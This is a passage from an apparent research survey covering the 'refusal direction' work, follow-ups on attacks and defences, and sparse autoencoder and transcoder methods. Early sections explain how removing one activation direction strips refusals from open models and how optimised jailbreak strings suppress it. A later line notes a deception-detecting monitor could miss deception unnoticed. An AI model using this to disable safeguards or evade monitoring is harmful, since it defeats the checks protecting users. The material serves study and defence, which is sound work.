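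With the direction removed, models could still decline harmful requests if the prompt told them to avoid harmful content. Llama 2's default system prompt does this. Without the direction, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of the requests in another test set when this prompt was present, and to 62.9% when it was absent. Arditi and colleagues suspected that removing the direction took away the model's trained habit of refusing but left it able to follow a written instruction to be careful.

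They also studied a type of jailbreak that adds a string of apparent nonsense to the end of a request to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse. In Qwen 1.8B, an effective string reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen for a harmless request, while a random string of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to this direction normally attended to the request, but they shifted their attention to the effective string when it was added. The group acknowledged that this result came from one string on one model.

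"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes itself as an existence proof, not a careful study of how best to find such a direction. It also leaves open what the direction represents. "Refusal direction" was a convenient name, and the vector might stand for harm or danger instead.

### The dispute over credit

In April 2024 the group posted a preview of the paper on LessWrong without a related work section. Andy Zou, first author of *Representation Engineering*, objected that a section of his paper showed exactly the same thing. His co-author Dan Hendrycks posted the objection and continued the argument.

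Zou's group had found a direction in one model, Vicuna 13B, that separated harmful from harmless requests with about 90% accuracy, and had strengthened it to make the model refuse more jailbreaks. A demonstration notebook published with their code also used such a direction to get a model to answer a harmful request. They argued that making a model refuse less is the same operation with the sign reversed, and said they had tried removing directions but found it not worth the extra complication. Because Arditi had said that his group read the relevant section carefully before writing, Hendrycks called the omission highly unusual. He added that knowingly leaving out the closest earlier work is generally considered plagiarism or citation misconduct, though standards for a blog post are weaker.

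Arditi replied that the section dealt with making a model refuse more, and that his group had not known about the notebook, which covered one prompt on one model. In his experience, removing the direction reliably stopped refusals without spoiling the text, but subtracting it did not. In *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, however, he calls the request for a citation highly reasonable and the omission his group's fault. He also points out that the request appeared in the comment only after he had answered it, so his first reply addressed only the charge of duplication.

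The group added a section on related work and deleted the post's citation instructions. Nanda agreed the earlier paper was highly relevant, and Hendrycks said fair coverage in the final version would settle the matter. The June paper cites Zou and colleagues repeatedly.

Zou's group was right that the preview should have discussed their work, and they had already shown that a direction could increase refusal, but the charge that the result was the same goes too far. Their paper did not report making models stop refusing, and a notebook with one prompt could not show that the effect was consistent. Arditi's group showed that it was consistent across 13 models and measured the side effects. Panickssery made a similar case in the thread. She was not neutral, since she had mentored the project's first stage and later became a co-author, but she also said that the new work went beyond her own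 earlier post on the subject.

### Reception and the decision to publish

Nanda later called the paper probably one of the most influential he had supervised, and his most cited from MATS, with over 400 citations. He said it had inspired at least some research inside all the frontier laboratories, but he did not list the projects, so that claim rests on his word. He also said that for a time it was a common answer when he asked people what had drawn them to interpretability.

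The reaction surprised him. He had thought it was widely accepted that most concepts correspond to single directions, and he often met people who wrongly believed the paper had introduced steering vectors. He attributed the paper's influence to a convincing application that is hard to fake. When the preview appeared, he had said the aim was to check whether knowledge of a model's internals could be useful on a real task, and that the work was not mainly about safety.

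Other people also used the finding to strip refusals from open models. Nanda had thought publication was clearly fine, because it was well known that anyone could cheaply undo safety training with more fine-tuning. The paper made a similar argument. He has since written that he was wrong about the demand, because the new approach was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, which mattered to people with few resources.

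He still thinks such models would have been available anyway, and that the effect on research outweighs the rest. He had hoped the paper would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are, but he doesn't know whether it changed anything. His correction weakens the original argument more than he acknowledges. That argument assumed that anyone who wanted an unrestricted model would already go to the trouble of making one, but the demand showed that ease of use mattered.

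### Training models to resist it

The clearest documented use of the refusal direction by a large company is defensive. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) did the work for *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* at Meta, where Lei Yu was an intern. They first extended the jailbreak analysis, which had covered one string on one model, to four kinds of attack on three models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B). The attacks included optimised strings, prompts rewritten by another model, and handwritten templates.

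For each successful attack, they measured how the activations differed between the original request and the disguised one. The difference pointed largely opposite to the refusal vector, far more than chance would predict. When they reran the attacks while holding the activations at their normal level along that vector, the attacks largely stopped working, which is causal evidence that they depend on suppressing the refusal direction.

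For the defence, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and removed the refusal direction during some of the training passes so that the model had to learn other ways of recognising a harmful request. Because training changes the model, they recalculated the direction every four steps. They also mixed in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

The table shows how often a model gave a harmful answer after they removed its refusal direction:

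| Model | Before training | After ordinary refusal training | After training with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The training also helped against attacks that work through the prompt. For example, the success rate of the optimised strings on Gemma fell from 61.4% to 11.6%. General ability barely changed, and Llama's MMLU score went from 65.9% to 65.2%. Two other defences did slightly better against the optimised strings on Llama, but they needed about ten times as much computation.

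Some optimised strings still worked on the retrained Llama by making it switch to Italian or very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues had calculated the direction from ordinary English requests, and suggested using more varied ones. They ran all their experiments on models that were already public, so the paper shows that Meta researchers built on the finding, but not that Meta used it in a product. Nanda named a Meta paper on guarding against the technique as one of his favourite follow-ups.

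### Cones of refusal directions

A difference between averages gives one vector for each layer and token position, so it can't show whether other directions have the same effect. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for such directions. They worked at the Technical University of Munich, with collaboration and funding from Google Research. They used gradient descent to look for directions that met two criteria. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

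The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the average-based ones or better, with fewer side effects. For example, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1% on TruthfulQA unmodified, 52.8% with the average-based direction removed and 56.7% with the optimised one removed.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A cone of dimension N contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

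where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. With two directions, the cone is the quarter-plane between them, so (0.6, 0.8) lies inside it and (0.6, −0.8) does not. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight would push against refusal. The researchers drew 256 directions at random from each cone and tested them. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although the weakest directions did worse as the dimension grew. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

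Several refusal directions could act through the same mechanism even if they are orthogonal. Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction orthogonal to the average-based one and found that, in later layers, the activations also pointed less strongly along the average-based direction. This happened because the layers in between are nonlinear and mix the two.

They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, under which removing either direction must leave the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that met this standard and affected refusal far more than random ones did, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together had a larger effect than removing the average-based direction. This suggests that the directions control at least partly separate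 mechanisms.

An optimiser can find directions that work when a researcher intervenes on the model but that the model never uses by itself. To test for this, the group searched for prompt strings that suppress one of the independent directions. The strings they found jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so a prompt alone can reach at least one such direction. However, the group had trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had produced with the help of the average-based direction. This could have made the directions more alike than a broader search would have.

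### Harm and refusal

The disagreement between Zou's group and Arditi's was partly scientific. Zou and colleagues found that their direction could still be used to detect harmful requests after a jailbreak, while Arditi and colleagues found that a jailbreak suppressed theirs. Both results make sense if the model represents a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao and others found that models mainly encode harmfulness at the last token of the request, and refusal at the tokens that follow it, just before the answer. They calculated a direction at each position, and in some experiments steering along the two directions had opposite effects on the model's behaviour. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal. The researchers used the harmfulness signal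 to build a safeguard that detects harmful requests from the model's activations.

This challenges part of the Meta group's interpretation. Yu and colleagues had treated the refusal direction as a measure of harmfulness and described attacks as making a request look benign to the model. In at least some jailbreaks, the model apparently still represents the request as harmful but does not refuse it.

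*HARC* (2026) reports that the relation between the harm and refusal directions depends on depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, they diverge most in the late layers, and the paper finds a similar pattern in five families of models. It proposes that some jailbreaks exploit this divergence by suppressing refusal while the harm signal may remain. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, describes the single refusal direction as the geometric basis for later attacks and defences, and the cones and the separate harm signal as complications of it.

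### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as a question with missing information or a task they can't perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute calculated a separate direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete requests, and harmless requests that sound risky. They used Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

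To compare the directions, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also tested each direction on 200 requests, half of them harmful. They had chosen the requests so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of each kind. The table compares seven directions with a general safety direction, and shows what adding or removing each one did to Gemma's refusals of harmful requests, which started at 50%:

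| Source of the direction | Similarity to the general safety direction | Refused after adding it | Refused after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 100% | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 100% | 0% |
| Harmless requests that sound risky | 0.63 | 100% | 4% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.51 | 100% | 6% |
| Requests the model can't carry out | 0.30 | 99% | 45% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 0.23 | 100% | 45% |
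| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 98% | 34% |

Adding very different directions had nearly the same effect. They also made Gemma refuse 88% to 100% of the harmless requests, so they all increased refusal in general. They differed mainly in how the model refused. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it wasn't human.

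Sparse autoencoders gave a possible explanation. For each of the eleven categories, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 latents, out of 16,384, that best separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. Depending on the layer, 421 to 591 latents appeared on all eleven lists. The categories therefore seem to share a core set of refusal features, with other latents specific to a topic or a style of refusal.

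The claim that the directions have the same steering effect is too strong when they are removed rather than added. In Gemma, removing the directions derived from requests for help with crimes and hate speech eliminated refusals of harmful requests. Removing those derived from incomplete requests, requests the model can't carry out, and requests that treat the model as human left most of these refusals in place. The results for adding a direction also come from a very high steering strength, at which most refusal-related vectors would probably have their maximum effect. At lower strengths, the categories unrelated to safety responded more gradually.

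The result for Llama 3.1 is the hardest to reconcile with the 2024 paper. After removal of any of the eleven directions, the model still refused 35% to 64% of the harmful requests, compared with 50% before. Joad and colleagues suggest that the model has redundant routes to refusal. The two studies used different versions of Llama, different requests and different ways of identifying a refusal, so this is not a direct failure to replicate.

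### What stands of the single direction

The practical claim has held up for most of the open chat models tested: a simple difference between averages gives a direction that strongly controls whether the model refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues reproduced this as their baseline on newer models, and Yu and colleagues reproduced it on Mistral and on versions of Llama and Gemma. Researchers still use this method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which studies how refusal changes when a model must answer with the letter of a multiple-choice option, calculates the direction in the same way for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It checks that the direction behaves as expected with versions of the adding and removing tests.

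Directions other than the one identified in the 2024 paper also control refusal, some of them largely independently, and a model's representation of harm is at least partly separate from refusal. The paper's title encouraged the stronger reading that refusal is only one direction, but the paper claimed only that such a direction exists.

Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not extend to larger or proprietary models, and the question of scale is still open. The experiments by Yu, Wollschläger, Joad and their colleagues used models of at most 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest model in the original paper.

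## Sparse autoencoder variants and transcoders, 2024 to 2026

The sparse autoencoders of 2023 gave researchers interpretable latents, but the sparsity penalty made those latents activate too weakly, and larger dictionaries split general features into narrow ones. In 2024, laboratory teams addressed the weak activations. Independent researchers and fellows refined that work, found a remedy for the splitting, and adapted the same kind of network to trace circuits.

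### Shrinkage, splitting and absorption

Take a single latent whose direction has length 1, and a feature present at strength s. Training has to balance the reconstruction error against the penalty on the latent's value f:

loss = (s − f)² + λ × f

The loss is lowest at f = s − λ/2, so an active latent comes out too low by half the penalty weight, whatever its strength. In the earlier example, λ was 0.1, so a feature of strength 2 settled at 1.95. A feature of strength 0.04 would come out as zero, because its best value would be negative and the ReLU doesn't allow that. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 conference paper, describes how activations come out systematically too low and how subtle concepts may go missing.

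In a larger dictionary, one latent can split into several, which can leave no latent for the general concept. Bricken and colleagues had seen one base64 latent become three this way. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Leask and others doubled a dictionary's size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest represented old concepts more sparsely.

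In absorption, the general latent survives but has holes in it. Suppose a model represents "female name" along (1, 0) and "Lily" along (0, 1). Lily is also a female name, so the activation is (1, 0) at "Mary" and (1, 1) at "Lily". Two dictionaries can both rebuild these vectors perfectly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Latents at "Mary" | Latents at "Lily" | Sum at "Lily" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
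| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the "Lily" latent also represents the fact that Lily is a female name, and the general latent doesn't activate on Lily. This dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty than the first, whether the penalty is on the sum of the latents or on the number of active ones. A researcher who looked only at the latents would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name. Chanin and others named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Sparsity can also merge independent features that often occur together, giving one latent for "red triangle" where the model has "red" and "triangle".

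### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU

The laboratories' variants all separate the question of whether a latent is active from the question of how strong it is:

- Gated autoencoders (Google DeepMind) use one part of the encoder to choose the active latents and another to set their strengths.
- TopK autoencoders (OpenAI) keep the k largest latents at each token, set the others to zero and need no sparsity penalty.
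- JumpReLU autoencoders (Google DeepMind) learn a threshold for each latent. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. The penalty is on the number of active latents, so it doesn't push their values down.

Arthur Conmy, Tom Lieberum and Neel Nanda, who had all done independent work earlier, were among the co-authors of both DeepMind variants.

TopK and JumpReLU each have a practical drawback. TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however much the activation contains. With JumpReLU, a researcher who wants an average of, say, 32 active latents has to train several autoencoders with different penalty weights and pick the closest. All three variants still favor dictionaries that use few latents, so the incentive for absorption remains.

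### BatchTopK

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) kept the simplicity of TopK but let the number of active latents vary between inputs. Bart Bussmann was independent and Patrick Leask was at Durham University. MATS facilitated the work and AI Safety Support funded it, so it counts as fellowship research with a laboratory supervisor.

Their method applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. With n tokens in the batch, and z for the encoder's output at one token for one latent,

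f = z if z is among the n × k largest values in the batch, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a batch has three tokens, the dictionary has four latents, and k is 2. TopK keeps two values at each token, and BatchTopK keeps the six largest values overall:

| Token | Encoder's output | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 5, 0.3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 2.5, 2 | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2.5, 2 |
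| 3 | 3.5, 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 3.5, 1 | 3.5 |

TopK keeps a value of 0.3 at the first token but discards values of 2.5 and 2 at the second. BatchTopK keeps the same total number of values but chooses the ones that reduce the error most.

The loss is the reconstruction error plus a small term that trains latents that have stopped firing to reconstruct what the others missed. After training, BatchTopK replaces the batch rule with one fixed threshold, so that an activation's latents don't depend on which other tokens are in the batch. The threshold is the smallest value kept in a batch (2 in the example), averaged over many batches. A trained BatchTopK autoencoder is therefore a JumpReLU autoencoder with the same threshold for every latent.

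Bussmann and his co-authors trained sparse autoencoders on a billion tokens and tested the method on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models and degraded their predictions less. The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The lowest counts came mostly from the beginning-of-sequence token, where there is little to represent.

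The comparison with JumpReLU was closer. BatchTopK did better on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma it gave better reconstruction at every setting, but did less harm to the model's predictions only at the sparsest, with 16 active latents. The researchers didn't test whether people could interpret the latents, and assumed they would be about as interpretable as TopK's. BatchTopK's clearest advantage is convenience, since one training run gives the average number of active latents the researcher asked for.

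### Matryoshka autoencoders

In December 2024, Noa Nabeshima and a team of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda published the same remedy for absorption, which they had developed separately. Both named it after Matryoshka dolls, the Russian nesting dolls, and both borrowed the principle from Matryoshka representation learning, a 2022 method for training vectors that remain useful when cut short. Nabeshima, working on a grant from Lightspeed Grants, published first. About a week later, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda posted *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, the result of a MATS extension. Bussmann and Nabeshima then wrote a joint paper with Adam Karvonen and Nanda, deciding the order of the first two names by a coin toss, and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

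A Matryoshka autoencoder has one dictionary, but training treats it as several dictionaries, each inside the next. Choose a set M of sizes, the largest being the full dictionary. For every size m in M, the first m latents have to rebuild the activation alone:

loss = sum over m in M of ‖x − (b + first m latents × their directions)‖² + extra term for silent latents

The first latents appear in every part of the sum, so they have to be widely useful, while the last ones appear in only one part and can specialise.

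The two dictionaries for "Mary" and "Lily" show why this discourages absorption. Let M contain the sizes 1 and 2, with the "female name" latent first. At "Lily" the activation is (1, 1), and the losses are:

| Directions | Error with the first latent alone | Error with both | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Ordinary autoencoder training includes only the errors in the column where both are zero, so sparsity favours the dictionary with the hole. Nested training also includes the errors in the column before it. If the general latent does not fire on "Lily", the smallest dictionary has no latent to reconstruct the activation with, and its error doubles.

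The researchers first tried the method on artificial data with features arranged in a tree, so that a child feature could occur only with its parent. In an ordinary autoencoder, the parent's latent did not fire when one of the children was present. The Matryoshka version recovered the true features almost exactly. They then used a four-layer model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents kept both the general latent and the specific ones.

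The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. To measure absorption, the researchers trained probes to find the direction for a token's first letter, found the matching latents, and counted how often such a latent failed to fire because a latent for a specific token had taken over. With an average of 40 active latents:

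| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 70% | 72% |

The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, because absorption lets an autoencoder reconstruct activations accurately with fewer latents. Training also took about 50% longer. The earlier forum post reported similar results for a different layer and a dictionary of 36,864, with absorption rates of about 0.03 and 0.29. Nesting also made the latents unequal, with the first 2,304 accounting for roughly two-thirds of those active at any one time.

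### What the benchmarks measured

Researchers had no agreed way to judge which of these variants was best. Reconstruction and sparsity are easy to measure, but absorption improves both while making the latents less useful. Several fellows therefore built tests of how well dictionaries work for the tasks people want to use them for.

In early tests in 2024, Karvonen, Can Rager and others evaluated sparse autoencoders on models trained on board games, where the features are known in advance. That work also introduced p-annealing, a training variant that became a standard baseline. Later that year Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, again through MATS, tested how well sparse autoencoders could be used to remove concepts from language models. One test starts with a classifier that has learned a false cue, such as identifying nurses by whether the text is about a woman. The researchers remove the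 latents for gender and check whether the classifier improves at its real task. They used a language model to pick those latents, which a person had to do in an earlier version of the test. The other test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents for one class and checks whether a classifier for that class gets worse while classifiers for other classes do not.

SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and twelve others released in December 2024, brought these tests together with others, along with ready-made autoencoders of six types: ReLU (the original design), Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and p-annealing. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues compared their Matryoshka autoencoders with all six, using the same training data in the same order:

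| Test | Result for Matryoshka |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations | Slightly worse than some others, including BatchTopK |
| Language model's predictions after the swap | Comparable, especially with many active latents |
| Absorption and splitting | Much less of both |
| Classifying text from the single best latent (35 tasks) | Best when few latents are active, and always ahead of BatchTopK |
| Removing a false cue | Clearly best |
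| Targeted probe perturbation | Clearly best |
| GPT-4o mini's success at predicting when a latent fires, from a description | Level with BatchTopK and ahead of many others |

They also trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On almost every test, the Matryoshka version improved or held steady as size increased, while the others often got worse. This matters more than any single score because researchers no longer need to train a range of sizes and guess which one suits a problem.

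The method's inventors produced these results, and Karvonen and Nanda helped to write both the benchmark and the Matryoshka paper. The forum post of December 2024 was less favourable. Its classification results were mixed, and descriptions of the later, more specialised latents were slightly less accurate than those for BatchTopK, though the differences there were small enough to be noise. Neither publication tested whether people found the latents easier to use.

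Other researchers have since found limits. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the method as a strong candidate for large dictionaries but points out that nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same general features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes how correlated features get mixed into one latent, especially in narrow dictionaries. The innermost dictionary of a Matryoshka autoencoder is narrow by design, and the paper proposes a modified version. Nesting appears to reduce absorption but leave the autoencoder somewhat exposed to this mixing.

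### Transcoders

All these variants describe what a model's activations contain at one point. They don't show how an MLP turns one set of features into the next, which is hard to trace because a typical latent's direction is spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced the MLP with a transcoder. MATS lists Dunefsky and Chlenski as fellows. They were at Yale and Columbia and had grants from AI Safety Support and the Long-Term Future Fund.

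A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It reads the stream x entering an MLP and learns to predict what the MLP will output:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

prediction = W_d z + b_d

loss = ‖MLP(x) − prediction‖² + λ × (sum of the latents z)

Each latent has an encoder direction e, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction d, which it adds to the stream. When a transcoder stands in for each MLP, the direct contribution of an earlier latent i to a later latent j at the same token is

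contribution = z_i × (d_i · e_j)

If d_i is (0.8, 0.6) and e_j is (1, −0.5), their dot product is 0.5. Latent i then contributes 2 on a prompt where its activation z_i is 4, and 0.5 on a prompt where z_i is 1. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

Patching and gradient methods can't separate what an MLP does on one input from what it does in general. Patching might show that a "Polish surname" latent before the MLP activates some later latent on a particular sentence. It would not show whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether the Polish latent has it in other sentences.

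To find a circuit, Dunefsky and his co-authors start from one latent, list the earlier latents that contribute most to it, and repeat the step for each of those, keeping only the strongest contributors each time. A similar formula traces contributions from earlier tokens through an attention head, using the head's attention weight on each token. They can also score every token in the vocabulary by multiplying its embedding by a latent's encoder direction. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Eastern European surnames.

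They tested the method by inferring what a latent responds to without reading any text that activates it. For one latent in GPT-2 small, they traced the circuit back to a semicolon at the current token and to years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that the latent fires on semicolons inside citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and found that this matched the texts that activate it. Several such studies are good evidence that the connections are meaningful, but a few chosen cases don't give a success rate.

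"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" (2024) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders. One researcher judged 50 random latents from each on Pythia-410M, without knowing which method each came from, and found 41 of the transcoder's latents interpretable and 38 of the autoencoder's. Sixteen of the autoencoder's 38 fired on a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder's 41. On GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as autoencoders with the same number of active latents. However, the researchers had chosen the learning rate by testing only transcoders, which may have handicapped the autoencoders.

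That parity didn't hold on Gemma 2, where the transcoders Google DeepMind trained later in 2024 did worse than ordinary autoencoders on the MLP's output.

Dunefsky and his co-authors tested transcoders on a known circuit, the one GPT-2 small uses to pick a later year. Earlier work had traced much of this computation to the MLP in layer 10. A handful of transcoder latents recovered most of the model's performance, and matching them took many more neurons. Individual latents fired on years in a certain range and raised the scores of the years after it. But performance dropped sharply when the researchers added the 24th latent, which raised the scores of all years about equally, and even the full transcoder fell short of the original model. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why a head attended to particular tokens.

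### Circuit tracing at Anthropic

The fellows and Anthropic took ideas from each other. Dunefsky and colleagues credited the idea of predicting an MLP's output to two earlier proposals, one by Adly Templeton's group at Anthropic, and wrote that nobody had explored it in detail. They also thanked Anthropic's Joshua Batson for the conversation that started the project.

In March 2025 Anthropic published its circuit tracing papers, which Batson co-authored. The basic approach was the same as the fellows'. Anthropic replaced the MLPs with wide, sparse networks, held the attention weights fixed so that latents affect each other linearly, and traced the contributions back from an output. It applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and built graphs of the latents active on one prompt, pruned to those that matter for a particular next token.

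Its main technical addition was the cross-layer transcoder. Latents at layer k read the stream there, as before, but can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

predicted output of MLP l = b_l + sum over layers k up to l of W_(k→l) z_k

Suppose the MLPs in layers 3, 4 and 5 all strengthen the direction for "French". Separate transcoders would show this as a chain of three latents with nearly the same meaning. A cross-layer transcoder can shorten the graph by using one latent at layer 3 that writes to all three layers. But it needs a decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer, which comes to 78 matrices in a 12-layer model instead of 12.

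Anthropic found that graphs from cross-layer transcoders were sparser than those from ordinary single-layer transcoders. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on Google's Gemma 3 models and found that the cross-layer graphs generally needed fewer latents and connections to account for a given share of the influence on the answer. Their published curve for this comparison covers a single prompt on a 1-billion-parameter model.

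Anthropic had already suggested the idea and would probably have reached circuit tracing without the fellows. Nine months before Anthropic's circuit tracing work, the fellows published a method for reading circuits from a transcoder's weights, along with evidence from open models that transcoder latents were as interpretable as autoencoder latents.

### Gemma Scope 2 and other users

The best evidence that a laboratory took up the fellowship variants is Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's open collection of autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It covers every layer of the base and chat versions, with dictionaries of up to a million latents. The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, used JumpReLU autoencoders. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the autoencoders and transcoders in the new collection still use JumpReLU,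 but they are also trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. In a company blog post, Google DeepMind (2025) described Matryoshka training as a state-of-the-art technique that helps find more useful concepts.

DeepMind didn't adopt BatchTopK, but it solved the problem that BatchTopK had been designed to avoid. In place of a penalty that grows with each active latent, the team used one that grows with the distance from a chosen target L*:

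penalty = λ × (2 / L*) × (number of active latents − L*)²

Researchers can now set a target of about 50 active latents with JumpReLU too. Keeping JumpReLU let the team penalise individual latents that fire too often, and they eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

The collection includes transcoders for every layer. The most useful version has a skip connection, which adds a learned linear map of the input, W_skip x, to the prediction so that latents don't have to represent the linear part of the MLP. Google DeepMind found this strictly beneficial and recommends these transcoders for tracing circuits. Cross-layer transcoders took so much computation to train that the team provided them only for the two smallest models. To reduce the computation, it initialized them with parts of the trained single-layer networks. Nested training also helped, because the team could take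 the first, most general latents from each layer and skip those that duplicated a latent from an earlier layer.

This is clear adoption but not an independent endorsement, because Nanda advised the project and had co-written the papers on BatchTopK, Matryoshka autoencoders and transcoders. Callum McDougall, who had organised the ARENA course, led the project. The technical report's evaluations cover reconstruction, how often latents fire, interpretability and skip connections, but don't isolate the effect of the nested loss. McDougall and colleagues say it is an open problem whether Matryoshka autoencoders resolve feature splitting, and that they are less excited about researching new architectures than about applying existing ones.

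Researchers who had no part in the original work have used both variants, sometimes outside language modelling. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) combines Matryoshka training with BatchTopK to study MAIRA-2, a medical model. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies BatchTopK to a model that generates molecules, using 1,024 latents with an average of 64 active, and cites as a reason that there is no sparsity penalty to tune. The CLIP paper develops its own nested design for a model that links images and text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026), which studies how long features last in a text, uses BatchTopK for all its autoencoders and follows the recommendation of Bussmann and his co-authors to use a fixed threshold after training.

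## Results that were corrected, narrowed or abandoned, 2023 to 2026

From 2024, tests by fellows, independent researchers and a non-profit contradicted some researchers' early hope that a large enough sparse autoencoder dictionary would list the features a language model really uses. In the same years, other researchers narrowed claims about a patching method, autoencoder errors and a toy model.

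*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defined precisely what it would mean for sparse autoencoders to find a canonical set of features, as some had hoped. The set would be unique (there is only one right set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers found problems on all three counts. Absorption is a further problem, because it makes even a sensible-looking latent unreliable.

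### Latents with silent gaps

David Chanin and his co-authors at LASR Labs, a research programme in London, tested the claim that a latent with a clear label, such as "starts with S", fires whenever the label applies. They identified feature absorption in the same work.

*A is for Absorption* starts with an autoencoder with four latents, trained on artificial data built from four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second feature appeared only alongside the first, the latent for the first feature stayed off whenever the second was present, as in the "Mary" and "Lily" example. The paper also proves that this arrangement lowers the training loss.

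They looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using the first Gemma Scope autoencoders and the task of identifying a word's first letter. One latent in layer 3 fired on words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It did not fire on "short", but a second latent that responds to forms of that word did.

The second latent's direction had a similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But the second latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Removing it reduced the model's ability to name the letter far more than removing any other latent. After the group took the S component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent had little effect.

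Chanin's group counted a case as absorption if a probe found the letter, every latent for that letter was inactive, and one other latent aligned with the probe had a much larger causal effect than the rest. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their count is probably too low, since it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17, because the model has moved the letter information to another token by then.

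A monitor built on a "deception" latent could miss deception in some contexts without any sign of it. Matryoshka training greatly reduces this problem, but it doesn't help autoencoders trained without it.

### Incomplete, divisible and dependent on the seed

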